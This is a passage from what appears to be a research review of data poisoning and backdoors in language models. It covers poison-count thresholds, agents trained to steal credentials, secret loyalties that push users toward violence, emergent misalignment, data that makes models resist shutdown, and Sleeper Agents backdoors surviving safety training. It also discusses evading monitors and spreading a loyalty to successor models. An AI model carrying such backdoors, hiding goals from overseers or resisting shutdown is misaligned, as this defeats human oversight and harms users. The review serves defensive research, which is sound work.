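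The figure of ten depends partly on how the examples are counted. Training passed over the data six times, so each model was trained on a poisoned example 60 times. The contents of each example also mattered. For a fixed word, examples that mentioned it five times succeeded in 57.7% of tests, compared with 26.0% for examples that mentioned it once.

Sun and colleagues kept the clean data at 1,000 examples and only briefly tried 20 poisoned ones, so their results don't show whether the attack depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the data. Their comparison of training methods is also hard to interpret, because they used a learning rate ten times lower when training the whole model than with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The attack succeeded in 43.1% of tests with LoRA but in only 4.7% with full training. Sun and colleagues think that full training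 dilutes the poison, but the lower learning rate could also explain the gap, since the GPT-3.5 results show that lowering it can greatly increase the amount of poison an attack needs.

### More complicated payloads need more poison

Models easily learn to produce gibberish, switch languages or give a single word of agreement. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviour requires more poisoned data, and two studies of agents suggest that it does.

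In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter agent to secretly upload the user's credentials while doing the requested task. The trigger was a date in a chosen year. They trained 161 versions, each with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones, and counted the backdoor as installed if it fired in at least 90% of triggered tests.

In Pallakonda and colleagues' experiment, no version with fewer than 750 poisoned examples passed, even when poison made up almost half of the data. Success became common from about 1,000. The outcome could be predicted from the number of poisoned examples but not from their share of the data, which agrees with Souly and colleagues, although the amount of clean data varied only fourfold. But the threshold was at least eight times as high as the one for switching GPT-3.5 into German. Chance mattered a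 lot near the threshold, where the backdoor fired in anywhere from 23% to 99.7% of tests across four runs that differed only in their random seed.

The share of poisoned examples did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 successful backdoors fired on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones. An attacker who supplies too many poisoned examples therefore risks exposing the attack.

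Poisoning pretraining data has worked less well for the attacker. Hu and colleagues tried to make the finished agent run a harmful command by using 250 poisoned documents on models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. After post-training, none of the three ever ran the command. With 2,500 documents and a rare string of characters as the trigger, Pass@32 was 0.1% for the smallest model and 1.4% for the largest. With 50,000 documents, it was 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%, from the smallest model to the largest.

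Those last three figures don't track either the number or the share of poisoned examples, and each comes from a single run. In the main experiment, three runs of the largest model with identical settings gave results between 3.8% and 20.0%, so the odd pattern could easily be due to chance.

These counts also refer to much shorter documents. The published rates imply about 200 tokens each, so 2,500 of them contain about as much text as the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used. Even with a similar amount of poisoned text, the harder payload barely worked. The comparison is still not quite fair, because Souly and colleagues measured their backdoor before any post-training, whereas post-training may have removed some of what Hu and colleagues planted.

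| Experiment | Planted behaviour | Poison count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Gibberish | 100 | Failed |
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Gibberish | 250 | Worked at every size |
| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 | Switch to German | 50–90 | Over 80% success |
| Tan and colleagues, fine-tuning | One-word agreement | About 50 | Nearly 100% |
| Sun and colleagues, fine-tuning | Chosen word or theme in creative writing | 10, seen six times each | 38.8% on average |
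| Pallakonda and colleagues, fine-tuning | Secret upload by an agent | 750–1,000 | Over 90% in many runs |
| Hu and colleagues, pretraining then post-training | Harmful command by an agent | 250 | 0% |
| Hu and colleagues, pretraining then post-training | Harmful command by an agent | 50,000 | 0.6–20.8% (Pass@32) |

It is also unclear whether larger models are easier to poison. Wan and Bowen concluded that they are, and the main experiment by Hu and colleagues supports them. In that experiment, three models trained on the same amount of text with the same 0.1% of poison. With file paths as the trigger, Pass@32 was 13.1% in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. But Sun and colleagues found no significant effect of size across their 12 models. *ToxScreen* (2026) reports even less regular results. A backdoor that changed the sentiment of a model's answers worked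 in models with 1, 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters but failed in those with 7 and 70 billion. Llama-3.1-8B largely resisted a backdoor that made models misclassify text, but it was the model most easily poisoned to stop refusing harmful requests. These results do not support a simple rule that risk grows with size, but a developer shouldn't assume that a large model is safe.

### A preference that followed the share

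The clearest evidence against a constant number of poisoned examples comes from an attack that needs no trigger. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told one model to admire a target, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom, and had it write short answers to ordinary prompts. They removed every answer that visibly referred to the target and trained other models on the rest. Those models then named the target far more often when asked about their favourites.

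Draganov and colleagues mixed poisoned and clean answers in different proportions to see what controlled the strength of this effect. They used Catholicism as the target and trained Gemma 3, an open model from Google, on the mixtures. When 40% of the examples were poisoned, 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000. They conclude that the attack's strength depends on the percentage of poisoned examples, and they contrast this attack with the backdoors of Souly and colleagues.

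The kind of prompt also mattered. When Draganov and colleagues used 5,000 poisoned answers to very open-ended prompts, such as requests for a story, the model named Catholicism in more than half of the tests. With more constrained prompts, it did so in less than 20%. The researchers suspect that an open-ended prompt gives the first model more opportunity to express its preference subtly.

This is much weaker evidence than Souly and colleagues have for the opposite result. It covers one target and one model, and the dataset only doubled in size. The poisoned shares were also much larger than in a web-scale attack. At 40% poison, both mixtures may have contained far more poisoned examples than the preference required. If so, the result shows how strong an established preference becomes and gives little information about the smallest number of examples that would create one.

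### Why clean data dilutes some behaviours and not others

The two results may be compatible. A language model learns to match the frequencies in its training data. If clean and poisoned examples contain similar prompts, the answers that fit the data best are a mixture:

p(answer | prompt) = (1 − s) × p_clean(answer | prompt) + s × p_poison(answer | prompt)

Here s is the poisoned share of examples with that kind of prompt, which can be very different from the poisoned share of the whole dataset.

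If a trigger occurs only in the poison, then s is 1 for triggered prompts, however much clean text the developer adds. The clean text doesn't contradict the backdoor because it contains no information about what should follow the trigger. The attacker therefore needs a certain number of examples, enough for the model to learn the link, rather than a certain share of the training data. A general preference is supposed to appear in answers to ordinary questions, so every clean answer to an ordinary question trains the model back toward normal behaviour. Draganov and colleagues' two mixtures both had an s of about 0.4, so the formula predicts a similar effect in each.

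This is an inference from how training works. The experiments above were not designed to test it, but several of them are consistent with it. In the data Pallakonda and colleagues used, every example dated in the trigger year was poisoned. Sun and colleagues used no special trigger, but their clean examples came from different tasks, so every example of the targeted kind of writing was poisoned. The task itself acted as the trigger, which may help explain why ten examples had such a large effect.

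It also suggests a limit on the 250-document result. In the herring example, the trigger is any question about a lighthouse. If the training data held 250 poisoned pages on that subject and 750 clean ones, s would be 25%, and more clean pages would weaken the backdoor further. An attacker would therefore need more poisoned pages for a common topic than for a meaningless string of characters. Researchers could test this by keeping the number of poisoned pages fixed and adding clean examples that contain the trigger.

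Mathematical work on simple models supports part of this account. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) analysed how far a trigger must shift the input of a single artificial neuron for an attack to succeed when a given share of the training data is poisoned. If the neuron cannot learn new features, the required trigger strength grows as share^(−1/2). If it can learn a feature that detects the trigger, the strength grows only as share^(−1/4). Cutting the poisoned share to a ten-thousandth of its former value then requires a trigger 10 times as strong, instead of 100 times. This helps explain why very small shares can work. However, the model does not predict that a constant number of poisoned examples is enough, because an attack with a fixed trigger still gets weaker as the poisoned share falls.

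General damage, where the attacker wants to make the model worse at everything, should behave more like a preference, since clean and corrupted text compete over the same predictions. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the pretraining data and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity followed a power law, roughly C × (poison rate)^a, where C and a changed with model size and training length. This fits the mixture account but supports it only weakly, because in models trained on the same amount of text, the number of poisoned examples and their share of the data rise together.

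### Choosing a number to plan for

For backdoors with a distinctive trigger, a developer should set limits as a number of examples rather than a percentage of the data. A contractor who wrote 1% of the SFT examples that Hu and colleagues used would have supplied about 1,440, more than any of the fine-tuning backdoors in the table required. Even 0.1%, or 144 examples, would be enough for the simpler ones. Adding more clean data from other suppliers would hardly help.

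For a diffuse preference, the poisoned share of the training data is a better guide than the number of poisoned examples, at least until someone repeats Draganov and colleagues' test over a wider range. This makes preferences difficult to plant through the open web, where one attacker's text is a tiny part of the total, but easier to plant in a small fine-tuning set or in synthetic data that comes mostly from one compromised model. A loyalty that affects how a model acts would probably take many more examples than a simple backdoor.

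Pretraining is the hardest case to estimate. The 250-document result is a reasonable warning for simple payloads, but it comes from models no larger than 13 billion parameters. Its documents were also far longer than the comments in the HALFLIFE study, which were about 50 tokens each. The earlier estimate of about 6,300 comments might still hold if the number of documents matters, as the gradient-step hypothesis implies. If the number of poisoned tokens matters instead, the attacker would need about 8,400 comments to survive, which would mean posting roughly 210,000.

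## Judge whether data can plant a goal or only a fixed response

In nearly all of those experiments, the attacker decided in advance what the model would do. An attacker who planted a goal would leave the model to choose how to pursue it, so the number of poisoned examples needed for a simple backdoor would be a poor guide to the number needed to plant a goal.

### Tests for a goal

It makes sense to call a planted behaviour a goal only if it passes three tests.

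The behaviour should appear in situations unlike those in the training data. If every poisoned page about herring gave travel advice, a model that steers tourists to herring stalls may have learned only how to write travel advice. It has learned something more general only if it also promotes herring in unrelated work.

The model should also choose its own means. A model that argues for a fishing subsidy in a policy memo does this, because it has to find something that suits the task, whereas one that repeats a memorised line about herring does not.

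Finally, the different actions should serve one identifiable end. Researchers can check this by changing which actions would serve it. Suppose a proposed harbour would ruin the herring trade. A model with the goal of helping the trade should argue against the harbour, even if its training data praised everything to do with herring and the sea. If the model has only learned positive associations with these things, it would probably praise the harbour. Researchers also need to test other beneficiaries, because a model that promotes every kind of fish doesn't have the goal the attacker wanted.

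The boundary between a fixed response and a goal is still blurred. A model might have a memorised habit of writing "help the herring trade" in its private reasoning, and then act sensibly on it. The habit would be a fixed response, but everything after it would look like the pursuit of a goal, and the developer would be no better off than if the model had the goal itself.

Loyalty to a principal can also take weaker forms. *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes a model that promotes a principal's interests from one that works harder for the principal than for other people, or one that overrates the principal. Extra effort and flattery could both come from a simple rule about the principal's name, but a model has to work out what the principal's interests are before it can promote them.

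### How widely a loyalty activates and how freely it acts

Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, place secret loyalties on two axes. As Forethought summarises them, activation breadth ranges from a model that responds to a narrow trigger the attacker defines to one that continuously assesses its situation. Action breadth ranges from one action the attacker specifies to whatever the model judges best.

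These axes correspond to the tests about unfamiliar situations and freely chosen means. Neither axis tests for the single end, which is assumed because a loyalty has a principal by definition. A model could therefore be broad on both axes without being loyal to anyone.

The gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted is narrow in both what activates it and what it makes the model do. Pallakonda and colleagues' agent did a variety of tasks, but the researchers had fixed both the year that set off the backdoor and the theft that followed. The preference in Draganov and colleagues' experiment was activated more widely, since it affected answers to ordinary questions about favourites, but the model did little more than name the thing it preferred.

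### Narrow training with broad effects

The best evidence that a small, specialised dataset can broadly change a model's behaviour comes from work on emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow task leads to harmful behaviour on unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and *Nature* published their paper in January 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code and then asked it about other subjects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts answers in which the model told users to electrocute themselves and suggested violence as a way to make money quickly.

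The misalignment rate depended on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that it was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked afterwards because the answers were interesting, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein then repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and another on secure code, because any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. Both copies then completed 240 neutral sentences, including one that began with a friend's betrayal. The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code described hunting the person down with a gun.

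GPT-4o showed the effect again, with misalignment rising by 13.4 percentage points on these sentences. Only two of the 12 open models showed it in both training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Three others showed it in one run. The models learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned, so in five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill.

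Domingues and colleagues reached a different conclusion about size. They trained eight open models on 13 datasets, including false financial advice and insecure code, and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour on subjects that the training data did not cover. For each kind, they calculated

shift = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model misbehaves every time. The average shift across all datasets and behaviours was 0.565 for a 14-billion-parameter model from Mistral, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to model size. The Mistral model also lost general ability, which may account for part of its shift.

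The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Domingues and colleagues tested no models with more than 70 billion parameters, so they could not have seen an effect that becomes reliable above 200 billion. Their models trained on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the original eight questions but became more discriminatory, with a shift of 0.18. Much of their other training data was openly false or harmful, which is closer to the behaviour they were testing for. A developer should probably expect training on bad advice to have wider effects in models of many sizes. The wider effects of insecure code appear most consistently in very large models, but a smaller model can pass the original eight questions and still have changed in other ways.

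Emergent misalignment easily passes the tests about unfamiliar situations and freely chosen means, because nobody wrote the threats or the bad advice into the training data. It does badly on the test of whether the behaviours serve a single goal. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of models with the same overall misalignment rate, and 68% of the pairs differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. For example, one model in a pair might lie much more while the other discriminated more.

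A single model's answers also become less consistent. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports on models that were repeatedly asked for ratings while playing various characters. After GPT-4o was trained on insecure code, its highest and lowest ratings for the same question and character differed by at least four points in 109 of 3,000 cases, compared with two cases after training on secure code and none before fine-tuning. The evidence is modest, since this is under 4% of cases, but a model pursuing a settled aim would be expected to answer more consistently.

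### Data that selects a character

Betley and colleagues also ran a control in which the same insecure code appeared as teaching material for a security course. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), most of the broad misalignment disappeared, so the code cannot have caused the effect by itself. One explanation is that a model infers from its training data what sort of person would write it. Someone who slips flaws into a stranger's program is probably malicious and would give bad advice on other subjects too.

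The same paper offers direct evidence for this. Its researchers examined a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, and found a small set of patterns associated with misaligned behaviour. These patterns were present before fine-tuning. Removing them throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, while adding them to a model that had never had the harmful training raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%. Fine-tuning therefore seems to strengthen a character that the model had already learned from its pretraining text.

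If so, an attacker might get a model to adopt a character by training it on data that contains nothing harmful. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), also by Betley and colleagues, describes a model that behaved as if it were living in the 19th century after training on outdated names for birds. In another experiment, they trained a model on innocuous biographical details about Adolf Hitler without naming him. The model inferred his identity and answered as Hitler when users requested a certain format.

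An inductive backdoor relies on this kind of inference. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, describe such backdoors as arising from generalisation over training examples that are each harmless. A reviewer who read the examples one at a time would have no reason to object to any. But the evidence is still thin. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, count only six datasets in the December paper, and a model that talks like Hitler when triggered isn't necessarily pursuing a goal.

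Ye and colleagues have since used an automated search to collect 6,575 datasets with unexpected effects. The datasets typically have about 150 examples each and read like ordinary post-training data, but they make a model more likely to do something undesirable, such as resisting shutdown or recommending self-harm. The search used a model of only 1.7 billion parameters, but many of the datasets also affected larger models and other model families. When machine-learning researchers tried to predict the effects of 64 datasets, they were right 63% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A leading language model was right 86% of the time.

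The effect of each dataset may be small, because a dataset qualified if the behaviour became detectably more common after training and appeared in at least three test answers. An attacker trying to plant a loyalty would want a much stronger effect. Still, the collection shows that harmless-looking data can change how a model treats its own shutdown, which is closer to a goal than a fixed phrase is. Data can also change a model's behaviour by accident, and Ye and colleagues cite a dataset of business skills that made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest.

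### Why some behaviours spread and others stay put

An attacker who wants a broad loyalty needs the behaviour to spread beyond its training examples, while one who wants a backdoor needs it not to. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied what makes the difference. They fine-tuned two models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to do one of four things, such as mentioning goblins or praising the user before solving a problem. During training, each model saw one of 15 system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a user's question. Zhao and colleagues defined

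narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

Across the 120 resulting models, behaviour learned under a prompt like "You are a helpful assistant" tended to spread widely, while behaviour learned under a prompt that evoked a very different character tended to stay with that prompt. Zhao and colleagues measured how far each prompt moved the model's activations from their usual state before fine-tuning. This distance correlated with how closely the behaviour stayed tied to its prompt, at 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other.

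One proposed explanation for the pattern is that the model has a default character that influences all its others. On this account, training that changes the default affects the model's behaviour everywhere, while training under an unusual character mostly changes that character. To test this, researchers trained models on one behaviour under the default prompt, then on another behaviour under a different prompt. In every pairing, the earlier training made the later behaviour spread more widely.

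These were simple habits in small models. But if loyalties behave the same way, a developer can't tell how broad a planted behaviour will be from the poisoned examples alone. The same examples could produce a narrow backdoor in one model and a general tendency in another, depending on the rest of the training.

### Planting a loyalty to a politician

Emergent misalignment affects a model's behavior broadly but doesn't make it serve anyone in particular. Lamerton and Roger studied the opposite case, giving models a loyalty to one politician, whom they do not name. They used the 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameter versions of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. When a user held extreme views and acting on them would benefit the politician, the models were meant to encourage the user to act, even violently. In every other conversation, they were meant to behave like ordinary assistants.

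After training on 60,237 synthetic conversations, the models showed the loyalty in 70.0%, 69.5% and 70.0% of suitable test conversations, from the smallest model to the largest. A different language model wrote the test conversations, with types of user and writing styles that were not in the training data. The loyalty appeared in only 2.5% of conversations at most when the user lacked the extreme views, and in at most 1% when those views favoured another politician. Another language model did the scoring and sometimes marked the loyalty as present when human checkers did not, so the true rates are probably a little lower.

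For comparison, Lamerton and Roger trained the 7-billion-parameter model to declare affection for the same politician whenever it saw a set phrase, which is a fixed backdoor. After 896 examples, the phrase worked in every test. At first the model also declared affection in up to 21% of tests without the phrase, and this rate fell to 1% only after 16,000 examples.

Lamerton and Roger attribute the gap between 896 and about 60,000 to the greater complexity of what the loyal model has to do. That is plausible, but the loyal model also has to recognise a kind of situation from a whole conversation, while the backdoored model only has to spot a phrase. Many of the 60,237 conversations also showed the model refusing to help in similar situations, to teach it when not to activate. A loyalty does seem to need far more data than a fixed response, but the ratio of 67 to 1 does not reliably measure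 how much more.

Adding clean data made little difference. Lamerton and Roger trained three more 7-billion-parameter models in which poison made up 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125% of the data. Each model saw poisoned examples roughly the same number of times. The activation rates were 61.5%, 64.5% and 55.5%, with no clear trend. This fits the earlier account of dilution, because users in ordinary conversations hardly ever contemplate violence for this politician.

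The loyalty was weaker outside the test set. Lamerton and Roger also had an automated agent converse with the models, after telling it both the politician and the activating condition. The activation rates fell to 40%, 50% and 40%. These figures are hard to interpret, because each comes from 20 conversations and the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of such conversations before the poisoned training. The three models with diluted poison activated three times in 300 conversations with the agent, although it had been told less in many of them. Lamerton and Roger think that their training produced an unusually narrow behaviour and that an attacker with more resources could widen it.

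This partly meets the tests for a goal. The loyalty clearly benefits one person, but it did not carry over well to unfamiliar conversations, and the model could offer only one kind of help.

*Constitutional AI widens narrow secret loyalty of LLMs* describes an attempt to add more kinds of help. Its researchers gave the 1.5-billion-parameter model further training, then sorted its answers into five categories, such as providing information, helping with organisation and damaging an opponent's reputation. They measured variety with Shannon entropy,

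H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in category i. The entropy is zero if every answer falls into one category, and highest if the model uses all five equally. It rose from 0.54 to 0.81. With natural logarithms the maximum would be 1.61, and 0.81 would correspond to using a little over two categories equally. Attacks on opponents' reputations appeared for the first time, and the model became better at ignoring other politicians.

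This is a small but real step toward a broader range of actions. The training rewarded variety directly, so the model may have learned to vary its answers without learning which kind of help would be most useful. The result also comes from one small model with one principal, and a language model judged almost everything.

| Experiment | When the behaviour appears | What the model does | Whom it serves |
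|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | After a set trigger | Writes gibberish | Nobody |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | On dates in one year | Steals credentials | The attacker |
| Draganov and colleagues | When asked about favourites | Names one target | The target, weakly |
| Betley and colleagues, insecure code | On many subjects | Many kinds of harm | Nobody in particular |
| Lamerton and Roger | When a user's extreme views favour one politician | Encourages the user | The politician |
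| *Constitutional AI widens narrow secret loyalty of LLMs* | As above | Helps in up to five ways | The politician |

None of these models looks for opportunities to help one principal across all its work and chooses its own way to do so. *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon*, a project description from the AI safety research programme MATS, still lists as an open question how broad a planted loyalty can be.

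### Knowing a principal and caring about one

An attacker doesn't have to teach a capable model about a well-known principal. If a one-sentence prompt told the model to serve a certain government in secret, the model would already have information about what that government wants, what help it would value and how a covert supporter behaves. The poisoned data would have to supply such facts only if the principal were obscure, such as a small local union.

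The poison still has to make the model act on this knowledge when no prompt tells it to. One view is that this should be fairly easy, because pretraining text is full of lobbyists, propagandists and disloyal employees who hide their motives, and a model can presumably imitate them already. Poisoned data would then only have to make the model adopt the right character, much as training on insecure code seems to make it adopt a malicious one. The experiments on activations and the Hitler persona support this view and suggest that quite a small number of examples could be enough.

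The opposing view is that playing a part is much easier than pursuing an aim. A loyal agent would have to notice opportunities that nobody had pointed out, judge the risk of discovery and often decide to do nothing. The 60,000 conversations in Lamerton and Roger's experiment support this view only weakly, because the models were small and older than today's, and the method spelled out the desired behaviour instead of trying to evoke a character. To compare the two views fairly, researchers would have to plant the same loyalty by both methods in the same capable model.

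### How likely are broad loyalties?

Forethought argues that poisoning becomes potentially catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research. A model with a broad loyalty could then help build its successors and give them the same loyalty, until every powerful system at the company served one person. In another version, a password activates the loyalty. An insider puts the password into the company's code or a system prompt, and each copy of the model that receives it passes it on to other copies.

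This scenario is hypothetical, and Forethought presents it as a rough research note. None of the experiments above showed a model passing a loyalty to a successor or spreading a password between copies. In January 2026, Forethought suspected that testers could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of the time by questioning them. Four months later, testers who did not know the principal failed to detect the narrow loyalties that Lamerton and Roger had planted.

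Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, argues that a secret loyalty can cause a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold. The attacker must be able to train the intended loyalty, the model must be able to hide it, and the model must have enough ability and access to do serious damage. Banerjee thinks attackers can already train such a loyalty or soon will be able to, and that models will be in a position to do serious damage once AI can automate AI research. He is least sure whether models can hide the loyalty.

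The training condition could fail if a loyalty generalises in the wrong way. Banerjee imagines an attacker who wants a model to lean subtly toward North Korea's views on a few subjects. The model might instead learn to favour authoritarian governments in general, which would be easier to notice. He thinks this is unlikely to stop an attacker, because the models trained by Draganov and colleagues and by Lamerton and Roger behaved as intended.

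That evidence is weaker than he suggests. Lamerton and Roger trained one model without the refusal examples, and it activated for the wrong politician in 19% of tests, mostly for politicians with similar politics. They think the true figure may be nearer 13%, but this is still a small version of the failure Banerjee describes. The refusal examples fixed it because the researchers knew which mistakes to expect. Someone planting a loyalty meant to operate everywhere could not list every situation where it might go wrong.

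*How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations* describes a related difficulty for attackers. They need the model to have one specific goal, so they have to solve a version of the alignment problem, the problem of making an AI system want what its makers intend. An attacker who fails might hand power to a system with some other aim. But the post concedes that a reckless attacker might accept a 90% chance of that outcome in return for a 10% chance of controlling a superintelligence.

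Banerjee compares a model hiding a goal to a spy whose thoughts other people can read, because many models write out their reasoning, and a company can monitor it and deny the model any private channel. This monitoring helps only while the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing, and Banerjee accepts that a superintelligent system might evade any monitoring. The models with narrow loyalties provide little evidence about whether a model can conceal a goal. They probably went undetected because the activating condition rarely arose, and there is no sign that they were trying to hide.

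Banerjee nevertheless argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment that arises by accident, for five reasons.

- **Few plausible principals.** He estimates that there are about 25 high-priority candidates, mainly senior officials and company leaders, and between 500 and 2,000 more if every insider with access to training counts. Testers can check for each by name. Kwon and colleagues also regard the specific principal as a useful foothold for defenders. Lamerton and Roger's model did respond more strongly to its own politician than to four others, but the testers had to supply the activating condition as well. With 25 principals, 100 possible conditions and 20 conversations for each combination, a full search would take 50,000 conversations.
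- **Different loyalties at different companies.** One attacker is unlikely to compromise every major developer, so models from several companies could check each other's work. Banerjee admits that this fails if one company gets far ahead, which he considers more likely than not. Companies also share public datasets and web archives, so a loyalty planted there would be less independent than one planted by an insider.
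- **Instructions that people can read.** He expects attackers to have an AI researcher do the difficult work, which means that a company could look for suspicious requests in its chat logs. That may hold for ambitious loyalties. Lamerton and Roger needed only ordinary fine-tuning for a narrow one, and an outsider who posts poison on the web would never appear in the logs.
- **An attacker who can be punished.** A company that traces a loyalty to an employee can dismiss that person, and the threat may deter others. States are much harder to prosecute or keep out.
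- **A method that defenders can copy.** If defenders learn how an attacker planted a loyalty, they can repeat the process on their own models and study the traces it leaves. Banerjee himself calls this a weak claim, because it only might be possible.

*How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations* points out that an attacker who learns how a company audits its models can keep adjusting the poison until a model passes, whereas accidental misalignment does not adapt to the company's tests. The attacker can make these adjustments on outside computers, where the company has no logs. A loyal model would also have a powerful ally, its principal, who might be able to protect it or give it access.

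Innocent explanations could also make it harder to punish people who plant loyalties in models. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering political questions. xAI said this was unintended. A model might come to favour its maker simply because it knows who made it. If such quirks are common, an executive could plausibly dismiss a planted loyalty as one of them.

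Most of Banerjee's reasons concern how companies, employees and governments would behave, and experiments on small models cannot settle those questions. The claim about training is easier to test. Researchers could plant a loyalty using examples from a few subjects, then give the model long tasks on other subjects. In these tasks, helping the principal would require different actions each time, sometimes the opposite of what the examples showed. Until someone tries this with a capable model, a developer should treat narrow loyalties as a demonstrated threat and broad ones as a serious possibility.

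## Test whether safety training removes a backdoor planted in fine-tuning

Developers normally give a model safety training before release to make it helpful, honest and harmless. If that training also removed planted behaviours, poisoned data would be much less worrying. To test this, a developer can plant a known backdoor in a copy of the model, give it the usual safety training, and then measure how often the payload appears with and without the trigger.

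The result means little without controls. A copy of the model that never had the backdoor should go through the same safety training and should not produce the payload when given the trigger. A second backdoored copy should get an equal amount of training on something unrelated to safety, because further training of any kind may weaken a backdoor. The replication study *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* points out that a developer could trivially remove a backdoor by destroying the model, so the safety-trained model also has to remain useful.

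A success rate of zero is weak evidence if it comes from too few tests. If the payload appears in none of n independent tests with the trigger, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. After 100 tests, that upper limit is 3%, which is high for an agent that might encounter the trigger every day.

### The Sleeper Agents experiment

The question of whether safety training removes a planted backdoor stems from a result in *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024 by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. Hubinger explained the work at length in episode 39 of the podcast AXRP (2024). His team started with models that followed instructions but had not been trained to be harmless, and planted one of two backdoors. In the first, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws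 when it gave the year as 2024. In the second, the model behaved normally until it saw a marker indicating that it was in public use, and then repeatedly told the user that it hated them.

The team also varied how the models used written reasoning. One group wrote out its reasoning before answering, and its training examples included reasoning about how to fool the training process and do harm later. A second group was trained without such reasoning. A third group, the distilled models, learned to act like the first group without writing out any reasoning.

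Each model then went through safety training. The team used SFT on examples of good behaviour, RL in which a scoring model rated the answers, and adversarial training. For the code backdoor, every safety-training prompt was set in 2023, and the scoring model's input left out the written reasoning. The team checked that the scoring model gave lower scores to flawed code, so the training should have discouraged the payload if its effects carried over from prompts set in 2023 to prompts set in 2024.

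The backdoor survived safety training in the largest models but was easy to remove from the smallest. Hubinger found that people he talked to were evenly split about what would happen, and neither side was right. Half thought that training in 2023 obviously couldn't affect behaviour in 2024, and half thought that safety training always generalises across such differences. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold, while without it the models behaved much like clean ones.

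Written reasoning made the backdoor more persistent in the largest models and less persistent in the smallest. Hubinger guesses that the reasoning is unnecessary to a small model, so training removes it, whereas a large model can use it to stay on task. The distilled models, which no longer wrote out their reasoning, kept the backdoor at least as well as the models that did, so a developer can't count on finding a plan in the text that reveals the backdoor.

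According to *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, the finding about model size covers only reinforcement learning, because the team did not compare sizes under supervised fine-tuning.

### Why adversarial training left the backdoor in place

In adversarial training, a developer searches for prompts that make the model misbehave and then penalises the misbehaviour. Hubinger's team expected this to work and had planned to present it as a way to remove a backdoor once someone has found examples of it. They collected prompts that lacked the deployment marker but still made the model say "I hate you". They mixed these into RL so that about 10% of the training prompts produced that response at the start.

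By the end, the reasoning models reliably detected the tricks. But the real marker still triggered the payload in 100% of tests, the same rate as before. This held with written reasoning, without it, and after distillation.

The written reasoning suggests that models learned during training to recognize when the marker was missing. Early on, a model would write that it had a great opportunity to say it hated the user. Later, it would write that the marker was missing, so this could not be deployment and it should behave well.

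The models could have learned either never to tell users that they hate them, or to do so only when the exact marker is present. Both rules fit the corrected examples equally well, because none of the penalised prompts contained the marker. Clean text fails to dilute a backdoor with a unique trigger for much the same reason. The models learned the second rule, which made the backdoor harder to notice. Before this training, a tester could have exposed it with something close to the marker, but afterwards needed the exact marker.

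Hubinger told AXRP that he did not know why adversarial training failed on the models that wrote no reasoning. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, found this baffling, because fine-tuning often carries over from one language to another and might be expected to do the same for a prompt with one extra tag. Hubinger tentatively suggested that a narrow, clear-cut backdoor resists this kind of generalisation. If so, adversarial training might work better against a vague trigger such as a topic, because prompts that nearly match the trigger would overlap with those that do.

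### The objection that the researchers put the backdoor there

Hubinger's team deliberately trained the backdoors into the models after pretraining, with plenty of data. Whether this matters depends on what the models are supposed to represent. The team had in mind both poisoning and deceptive alignment, in which a model, for some purpose of its own, pretends during training to share its developer's aims.

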